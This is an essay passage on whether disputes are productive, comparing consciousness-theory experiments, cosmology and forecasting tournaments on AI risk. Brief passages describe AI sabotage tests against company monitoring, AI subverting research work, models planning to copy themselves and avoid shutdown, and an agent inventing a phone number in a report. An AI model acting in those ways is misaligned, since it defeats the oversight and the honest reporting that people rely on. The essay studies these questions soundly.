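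Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the design, the predictions and how to interpret the possible results, and registered them in advance. They then showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields, and with electrodes already implanted in patients with epilepsy. The results appeared in Nature in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

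| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back; frontal areas add nothing | The prefrontal cortex holds it too | The prefrontal cortex held the kind of picture but not which way it faced |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active throughout; the second burst was mostly missing |
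| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between frontal and visual areas |

Each theory failed on an important prediction. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, because it ties consciousness to how brain areas are connected. Workspace theory predicted a second burst of activity when the picture vanished, because the brain should have had to broadcast the change.

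Each camp kept its theory and questioned an auxiliary assumption. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed the predictions that had succeeded and suggested that the implanted electrodes were too sparse to detect the synchrony. Dehaene's side suggested that people had no reason to notice when a picture disappeared, because their task didn't depend on it. In 2023, after the consortium presented its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their arguments was that the tested predictions did not follow from the theory's core ideas.

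All three replies are of the kind Duhem described, but the first two suggest further experiments, one with denser electrodes and one in which people have to report when the picture disappears. The camps also can't deny making the predictions that failed, because they wrote them down. The study did not settle which theory is right, but it produced data that neither camp would probably have collected alone. On this evidence, the dispute is productive.

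### What both sides expect by 2029

The groups that wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* have tried to find predictions of this kind. In July 2025 some members of both groups spent two days at a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They failed to find any. "We were all quite surprised when the effort failed," they wrote that November in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk by the two groups and Nicholas Carlini, the computer scientist who had brought them together. A search for cruxes in 2023 had not been much more successful.

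The key term in the statement is *strong AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which means AI that learns, adapts and acts on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. Both groups expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and both say it would stop being one if that happened within the next decade. They probably don't expect strong AGI before 2029. They make three forecasts for the years until then, which we can compare with events up to late 2026.

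**Benchmarks.** A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems. Both groups expect most existing benchmarks to *saturate* within a few years, meaning that AI will match or beat human experts on them. They think this could happen by 2027 or 2028 for every capability benchmark in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps even for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. This forecast is on course. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have replaced several well-known benchmarks within two years, and that the replacements are already nearing their limits. No model had reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with memory-management features that OpenAI designed (ARC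 Prize Foundation, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

**Everyday agents.** None of the authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The evidence so far is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials, but it also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Kapoor and colleagues add that agents remain much weaker at using a screen than at working with text.

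**Scientific discovery.** Both groups expect that in early 2029 AI will not be able to discover new science independently. This is the boldest of the three forecasts and now looks the most doubtful. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many had computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Whether this counts as independent discovery of new science depends on who chose the problems and whether mathematics is a science, and the joint statement settles neither question.

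Even a clear failure of the third forecast would not favour one group over the other, because both made it. The forecast about everyday agents has a different weakness. The forecasters said only that failure wouldn't surprise them, so they won't have been wrong even if AI books flights perfectly in 2029. Similarly, the claim that every listed benchmark could saturate by 2028 won't have been wrong if some don't.

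The groups differ about later dates. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, somewhat later than their earlier estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI any time soon, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

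So waiting is a weak test. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, which means he gave a roughly even chance that strong AGI would not arrive by the end of that year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are almost certain that it won't, its non-arrival will favour them by a likelihood ratio of about 2. If it does arrive by then, they will have lost, as they acknowledge, but that will be too late to help anyone prepare. They have also written that people might not recognise AGI even after someone had built it, which makes it harder to agree on who should judge whether it has arrived.

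People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree among themselves about a nearer deadline. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines the prediction precisely enough to test and puts its chance at about 6 per cent. Its author also wishes that Anthropic had predicted some intermediate steps. If the deadline passes without powerful AI, Anthropic's forecasting will look worse, but that will do little to favour sceptics over concerned researchers who also expected the prediction to fail.

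### Why the forecasts coincide for so long

A piece of arithmetic called Amdahl's law helps to explain the failed search. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work of AI research and does it *s* times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does its share almost instantly, automating half the work makes research twice as fast. Automating 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast, and 99 per cent a hundred times, so most of the acceleration comes when the last tasks are automated. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible both with an approaching explosion in the pace of research and with a bottleneck that never goes away.

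CSET's report on a workshop it held that July, apparently the same one, describes several such possibilities (Toner, Beers and colleagues 2026, *When AI Builds AI*). In one, an explosion, the automated share of the work keeps rising until people have nothing left to do. In another, a fizzle, AI automates more and more of the work but each advance becomes harder to find. In a third, a few tasks are hard to automate and delay everything else. In a fourth, the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new work that only people can do.

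Each camp can also explain away evidence against it, as Toner and colleagues found. When AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, a person who expects slow progress blames a lack of general intelligence, while a person who expects fast progress blames poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, the person who expects slow progress replies that those were the easy ones. This is the Duhem problem again, and it makes it hard to find a prediction that either camp would accept as decisive.

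### Measuring the automation of AI research

The two groups said at the end of their joint statement that they were working on metrics that would help distinguish between the two futures they predict before either arrives. They do not appear to have published any by late 2026.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the most detailed proposal for such measurements. It sets out 14 metrics, because existing benchmarks mainly measure software engineering and reveal little about how AI companies work. Five involve experiments, such as comparing AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Two come from staff surveys. Three would track daily work, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert the work. The other four cover staff numbers, how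 computing power is used, the share of research spending that goes to it, and what AI systems are allowed to do without a person's approval.

No single metric would settle much. A company might cut its research staff because AI does their work or because it is short of money. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI makes more of the high-stakes decisions and its work also contains more errors, oversight is probably falling behind. Some of the data is commercially sensitive, so they suggest that companies report it in confidence to governments or auditors. That would help officials, but it might leave everyone else unable to see some of the evidence, as METR's readers were after Anthropic's redactions.

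Some of these metrics could distinguish between the possibilities that Toner and colleagues describe. In an explosion, researchers should find less and less to do while the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls faster and faster. With an expanding pie, their tasks should change, but they should still have a full day's work. But Chan and colleagues didn't design the metrics to test the two camps' views against each other, and neither camp has given probabilities for the results.

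Kapoor and Narayanan have begun a different kind of measurement with a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the team chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an AI agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work on a scale of 1 to 6.

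The agents got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. They did all the engineering but abandoned promising ideas after small tests, and when AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went much the same way. Newer models have since appeared, so these results do not establish what AI can do now.

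Before the runs, twelve collaborators made predictions. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" was 30 per cent. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. These predictions meet the condition of commitment, but nobody who wrote *AI 2027* took part. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is not imminent.

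The result also leaves many auxiliary assumptions to dispute, so an author of *AI 2027* could accept the grades and keep his forecast. Two-thirds of the collaborators thought a failure might reflect the software around the model rather than the model itself. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's ability to do AI research. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that progress in AI may depend less on open-ended research than on improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well.

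### Does this make the dispute a stalemate?

The failed search suggests a pessimistic argument:

1. A dispute is productive only if the camps make diverging predictions that someone can test.
2. The two camps' forecasts diverge only near strong AGI.
3. So the dispute is not productive now.

The quantum case refutes the first premise. Bohm and his opponents predicted the same observations, yet their disagreement led to Bell's theorem. A weaker and more plausible premise is that disputes without rival, testable predictions are less likely to be productive, and slower when they are. Bell's theorem came twelve years after Bohm's theory, and several more years passed before anyone tested it.

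The second premise is roughly true of the forecasts in the joint statement. But the statement represents the views of a handful of people, and the workshop participants were looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. The camps' predictions may diverge sooner on intermediate claims about what AI can do and how its behaviour changes as it becomes more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events such as elections. They think skilled teams with simple tools already forecast such events almost as well as anyone can. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside summary that they reviewed, treats both claims as part of their case against superintelligence. Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason evolution would have brought human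 abilities to their maximum, so AI could well surpass them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that they can't work out exactly where he disagrees.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This counts against the prediction if giving to charity is against the donor's interest, which a donor who cares about the charity might dispute. The two sides could have decided beforehand whether donations would count, but they had not agreed on a test.

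**Control.** The joint statement narrows the two groups' disagreement about control without alignment. Both accept that nobody has solved alignment for current AI systems and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. The *AI 2027* group agrees that other safeguards can help to manage weaker systems, but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

One of the metrics from Chan and colleagues could test this. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws into code in a realistic copy of its research environment, then count how often its monitoring caught the attempts. If the company repeated this with each new model and improved its monitoring at normal cost, Narayanan and Kapoor should expect the detection rate to hold up, while *AI 2027* implies that it would fall at some point. For now, a steady rate would not count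 against *AI 2027*, because its claim is about superhuman systems. *AI 2027* would have to specify the level of ability at which the decline should begin.

**Coherence.** Researchers disagree about how misalignment changes as AI becomes more capable. Many who fear a catastrophe, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that more capable agents behave more consistently, as if pursuing a goal. If the goal is bad, greater ability makes them more dangerous. In a 2023 essay on what he called the hot mess theory, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, so he expected AI to go wrong more like an industrial accident than like a plot.

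Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues later tested the idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They divided a model's errors into *bias*, the part that stays the same when it repeats a task, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as variance's share of the total error, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is coherent. Incoherence grew as models reasoned for longer. The effect of a model's size depended on the task, though in several settings larger models were less coherent than smaller ones.

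This is limited evidence against the expectation that capability brings consistency. Giving a wrong answer on a test differs from pursuing a goal over several months, and people who expect coherence to increase did not agree to this measure in advance. A system could also be dangerous with only enough consistency to finish what it started.

**Supervision.** Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and overseeing it, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth the money. In *AI 2027*, people instead quickly give AI systems more and more autonomy. Companies could show which is happening by publishing lists of actions their systems may take without approval, another metric that Chan and colleagues propose. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that people should choose to keep control, so if companies hand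 it over, the two can reply that the companies made a bad choice.

The camps disagree about several things that researchers can test before strong AGI arrives, and some of the evidence is already coming in, so the pessimistic conclusion does not follow. But the camps usually haven't committed to probabilities or agreed how to judge the result, so each side can decide afterwards what the evidence means. This is easier to fix than having no testable disagreements. For the next round of research questions, for instance, members of both camps could write down the probability that an agent's paper will be accepted, agree on the model and the software around it, and say what each would conclude from either outcome. Kirgis and colleagues have said they would welcome adversarial collaborations of this kind.

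## Disagreement that narrows as evidence comes in

When two camps have written down their predictions and a result comes in, an observer would expect their views to move closer together. One can check by comparing each camp's estimates from before and after the result, but whether the gap has narrowed depends on how one measures it.

Astronomers have had two long disputes about the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. They express it in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years). In the first dispute, Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann put the constant between 50 and 60 in the 1970s, while Gérard de Vaucouleurs put it near 100. Both sides claimed accuracy within roughly 10 or 15 per cent, so at least one had badly underestimated its errors. The Hubble Space Telescope later let astronomers measure distances to pulsating stars in much more remote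 galaxies, and in 2001 Wendy Freedman and colleagues reported a value of 72, give or take 8. Sandage's group still got 62 in 2006, but hardly anyone now defends 50 or 100.

The present dispute is about a much smaller difference. Cosmologists can calculate today's rate of expansion from the oldest light in the universe, which the Planck satellite mapped. Adam Riess's team measures the rate more directly, using pulsating and exploding stars.

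| | From Planck | From Riess's team | Gap | Gap divided by combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s | 67.3 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 2.4 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Around 2020 | 67.4 ± 0.5 | 73.04 ± 1.04 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The gap shrank a little, but the errors shrank by more than half, so the remaining gap became much harder to attribute to chance. If the errors are random and as small as both teams say, a gap like the earlier one would occur by chance about one time in 60, and a gap like the later one about one time in a million.

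This was progress, even though the two sides now contradict each other more sharply than before. Astronomers learned that either a method has an undiscovered fault or the standard theory of the universe is missing something. A gap can matter more even as it shrinks, so an observer should compare its size with the margins of error each side reports.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Credences don't come with error bars, but comparing them involves a similar choice. The obvious measure is the difference in percentage points. By this measure, a move from 25 to 20 per cent is 250 times as large as a move from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, though the person who made the smaller move now thinks the event is a fifth more likely.

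The alternative is to compare odds. A credence of 25 per cent means odds of 1:3, and a credence of 0.1 per cent means odds of 1:999, so the first person's odds are 333 times the second's, a gap of about 8.4 doublings. Counting doublings measures the gap in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds.

The two measures respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose these two people agree that an observation favours a catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 3. Three such observations multiply both people's odds by 27, which raises one person's probability from 25 to 90 per cent and the other's from 0.1 to 2.6 per cent, so the gap grows from 25 to 87 percentage points. After ten, they are at 99.99 and 98.3 per cent, less than two points apart. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap in percentage points faster, since three equally strong observations against a catastrophe would leave them at 1.2 and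 0.004 per cent.

The gap in log-odds stays at 8.4 doublings because both people multiply their odds by the same number. People who see the same evidence and agree about what it means never get closer by this measure. If two people's log-odds converge, they have seen different evidence, interpreted it differently, or deferred to each other.

A legislator deciding how much to spend on prevention should care about percentage points, since the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Someone who wants to know how people respond to evidence will learn more from log-odds. But log-odds give a lot of weight to differences between tiny probabilities, which people may not be able to judge.

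### Agreement without new evidence

Several measurements of the speed of light published between the late 1920s and 1941 agreed to within about 10 kilometres per second, but all were too low. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an error of 4. Around 1950 new methods gave about 299,792, the figure physicists use today, so Birge's value was wrong by four times its stated error.

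Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined this case and others in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986). They found that physicists had repeatedly claimed more accuracy than they had achieved, and suggested how successive results could cluster around a wrong value. Experimenters who get a surprising number look hard for mistakes and correct the ones they find, but they stop looking when they get the number they expected. Results can therefore drift towards what the field already believes without anyone cheating.

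Narrowing of this kind is weak evidence that research is progressing. One safeguard is blind analysis, in which researchers hide the final number from themselves until they have settled on a method, as some teams measuring the Hubble constant now do. Another is to repeat the measurement using a method with different sources of error, which is how physicists discovered the mistake about light.

Forecasters can conform too, and more openly. In a 2023 study of AI risk, one sceptical participant explained raising a forecast this way: "Doubling forecast in light of most people being above me. Wisdom of the crowds." A conciliationist would approve, and the participant may well have become more accurate. But the participant was responding to forecasts already in the study, so the gap narrowed without any new fact about AI.

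### When shared evidence should bring people together

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on what they called the merging of opinions. It concerns two people who start with different beliefs and then see the same endless series of observations. If both update their credences correctly, and neither has ruled out anything the other considers possible, their predictions about the rest of the series will almost certainly become as close as one likes. The second condition is met, for instance, if each gives some probability, however small, to the other's entire account of how the observations arise.

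The theorem sets no limit on how long merging takes, and two people can still be far apart after a thousand observations. It also covers only what both will go on to observe. They may predict every observation alike and still disagree about something that has no effect on the observations. In the dispute over AI, the catastrophe itself might also end the observations.

Until their predictions merge, the same evidence can push two reasonable people in opposite directions. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that this can happen when people also disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means.

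Suppose an inspector reports no faults at a chemical plant. Two neighbours each thought it 50 per cent likely that the plant was dangerous, and they agree about how inspectors behave:

| | Chance of a clean report if the plant is safe | Chance of a clean report if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Honest inspector | 90% | 30% |
| Corrupt inspector | 50% | 90% |

A corrupt inspector clears most dangerous plants because their owners pay him to. The owners of safe plants see no need to pay, so he sometimes invents a fault to pressure them into paying. One neighbour is 90 per cent sure that this inspector is honest. She puts the probability of a clean report at 86 per cent if the plant is safe and 36 per cent if it is dangerous, so when the report is clean, her credence that the plant is dangerous falls to 30 per cent. The other neighbour is 90 per cent sure that the inspector is corrupt. He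 puts the probability of a clean report at 54 per cent if the plant is safe and 84 per cent if it is dangerous, so the same report raises his credence in danger to 61 per cent.

The two neighbours began in agreement, read the same report, made no mistakes and ended 31 points apart. This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because after enough inspections and accidents both would find out what sort of inspector they had. A widening disagreement is therefore poor evidence, at least early on, that people are being unreasonable, and an observer may be able to tell from it which further question they need to settle.

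### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, has twice tried to narrow the disagreement over AI through discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its 2022 attempt, in which 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. The others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The forecasters deliberated in four stages, and the institute rewarded them both for their own accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

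The tournament's organisers hoped that experts would supply knowledge, superforecasters would supply judgement, and the two groups would converge on good estimates. The groups did not converge, as Scott Alexander recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. They disagreed most about AI: the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. In July 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few participants, even among the most active, had changed their minds.

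Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions about a future so distant that they would never be shown to be wrong. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

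The overestimate suggests that these participants spent most of their time among people who shared their views. The other part of the argument is weaker, because four months is a short time and the participants mostly exchanged arguments about evidence that already existed. Ideal reasoners with nothing new to observe might have kept disagreeing too, unless they gave considerable weight to one another's opinions.

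Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary explanations. One said he often waited more than a week for feedback on a forecast and had forgotten his reasoning by the time it came. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle so complex a subject and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another commenter said that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Dropout that high can move a group's median even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

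### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Several critics of the tournament, including Alexander, suspected that the participants had not spent enough time on the arguments about AI. In response, the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work out together what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how it went.

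They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to give an existential catastrophe more than 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs, one from each group, for about 35 moderated video calls.

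The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or any collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The amount of narrowing depends on how it is measured.

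| | Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Medians, in doublings of the odds | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8% |
| Means, in percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | 16% |
| Means, in doublings of the odds | 6.2 | 6.1 | 2% |

The choice of measure also affects how much of the change is attributed to each group. In percentage points, the concerned group accounts for almost all of the change in the medians, while in log-odds the sceptics account for nearly two-fifths of it. The sceptics' mean, however, fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent because two of the most worried sceptics became less worried.

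The median forecast in a group of 11 is the middle person's forecast. In the concerned group, the same person was in the middle at the start and the end, and went from 25 to 20 per cent. If this participant had stayed at 25, the group's median would not have moved, even though five others also lowered their forecasts. The participant said they lowered theirs because people had begun to take the risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had come out in March, and politicians and the public were starting to respond.

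Two other concerned participants gave similar reasons, and one of them lowered their estimate from 60 per cent to 30. Of the remaining three who lowered their estimates, one had decided that an AI takeover might leave some people alive, another had revised a comparison with the other human species that died out after ours arose, and the last gave no reason.

Much of the narrowing therefore had little to do with the debate. That is disappointing for anyone who wants to know whether debate works. But the marker is whether the gap narrows as evidence comes in, and the public reaction to GPT-4 was evidence about how well society would protect itself. The sceptics drew different conclusions from the events of that spring. One raised their forecast partly because people who had built the technology, such as Hinton, were worried. Another expected regulation to slow AI research and lowered theirs.

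The lowest forecasts are less reliable. One sceptic, who ended at 0.0001 per cent, admitted to "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes". Another's forecast rose tenfold or more only because the original contained a typing error. The wording of the question also matters. When the institute surveyed the public in 2022, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk if asked for odds instead of percentages, about a million times lower according to a comment on the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be less susceptible, but nobody had tested them.

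Adversarial collaborations often fail to converge, including those that run experiments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scientists answered when asked whether they or their opponents had changed their views. About 34 per cent described a change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent said in effect that it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own hypothesis held and when their opponent's did. A single probability of catastrophe by 2100 can't express a conditional answer of that kind.

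### How much one question can be worth

The participants also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Each participant then gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and slower ones on four, one of which had a later deadline. For every question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and what their credence in catastrophe would be if it was.

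Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. The *value of information* is how far learning the answer to a question is expected to move one person's credence. They measure the distance from a present credence *r* to a later credence *q* as

D(*q*, *r*) = *q* log(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)).

The value of information is the average of this distance over the two possible answers, weighted by the probability of each. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7. The question is worth about 2 per cent as much to her as asking an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. Most participants' best questions were worth more than that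 to them. The best question was worth about 5 per cent as much as the oracle to the median concerned participant, and nearly 10 per cent to the median sceptic.

The *value of discrimination* is the disagreement between two people now minus their expected disagreement once the answer is known. It is positive if they should end up closer and negative if they should end up further apart. Disagreement between credences *a* and *b* is measured here as D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), which for a yes-or-no question equals the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. Both gaps shrank in the study, so multiplying them makes the narrowing look largest, at about 27 per cent between the group medians.

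Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the best for bringing the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. This question, counting its two versions together, was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

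| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's two estimates of the chance of a yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22 per cent. They then report that the expected gap falls by 5.35 per cent, from 22.7 points to 21.48. Calculating the new gap from the pair's own answers gives about 21.7 points. The 5.35 per cent is correct for the logarithmic measure, but they applied it to percentage points to get 21.48. Either way, the best question they found would be expected to remove about a twentieth of the disagreement.

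### Why the expected gap hardly shrinks

The effect is small partly because a person's credence today, if consistent, must equal the average of the credences they might have after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each one is. One sceptic in the study guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, then realised that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten. For the same reason, someone whose forecast is 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it will ever reach 1 per cent.

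Now take two people with credences *a* and *b*, where *a* is higher, and suppose they agree that a crux has probability *p*. Then

*a* = *p* × *a*<sub>yes</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *a*<sub>no</sub>

*b* = *p* × *b*<sub>yes</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *b*<sub>no</sub>

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

*a* − *b* = *p* × (*a*<sub>yes</sub> − *b*<sub>yes</sub>) + (1 − *p*) × (*a*<sub>no</sub> − *b*<sub>no</sub>).

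The left-hand side is the gap today, and the right-hand side is the expected gap after the answer. If the person with the higher credence would still have the higher one whatever the answer, the two sides are equal, so the gap is not expected to shrink. If one answer would make the two people change places, the expected size of the gap is larger than today's.

Rosenberg and colleagues give sample figures for two people with separate cruxes. Suppose instead that the figures were answers to one question, and that both people gave a 20 per cent chance of a yes. The concerned person is at 25 per cent and would move to 6.2 on a yes or 29.7 on a no. The sceptic is at 1 per cent and would move to 3.37 on a yes or 0.41 on a no. A yes would therefore narrow the gap between them to 2.8 points, while a no would widen it to 29.3. Weighted by the 20 and 80 per cent chances of those outcomes, the expected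 gap is 24 points, the same as it is now.

This result applies to gaps measured in percentage points. The expected gap in log-odds can grow or shrink even when two people give the crux the same probability. But the institute's own measure is convex, so a similar restriction applies to it. When both people give the crux the same probability, their expected disagreement on that measure can stay the same or grow, but it can't shrink.

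Blake and Yael can expect to converge only because they disagree about what the evaluators will find. Yael puts the chance that they will find the abilities at 31.5 per cent, which leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points. Blake puts it at 15 per cent, which reduces the expected gap to 20.9. The compromise figure lies between the two. If the evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to 30 points, because Blake's view would barely change. Most of the expected narrowing across the study comes from the chance that years will pass without bad news and the concerned group will worry less.

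Convergence therefore depends on the two camps making different predictions. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams looked for such predictions and couldn't find any. If both camps expect the same things until shortly before strong AGI arrives, neither can expect the news in the meantime to bring them together.

Some questions would probably push the groups further apart. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would, by 2030, halve their own estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant at 30 per cent, would drop to 15 if they did and rise to about 34 if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001 per cent, would keep the same estimate either way. Both thought the change unlikely, so they could expect to end up about 33 points apart. For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their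 minds. The two groups' top five questions did not overlap.

The participants' own answers imply that the best single question would close about 5 per cent of the gap by 2030. A gap that stays open through eight weeks of discussion is therefore about as probable in a productive dispute as in a stalemate, so the flat results are very weak evidence for either. Answering many questions could close more of the gap, but the study did not cover what participants would believe if several were answered at once.

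### The gap depends on the question

The two groups were much closer on some questions about AI than on others. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in human well-being that leaves the median person rating life below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
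| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| One of the wider set of outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| One of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| One of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| One of them at any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

Over a thousand years, the two groups' probabilities of AI going badly differed by only ten percentage points, but the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100 and the sceptics spread theirs over the centuries after. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

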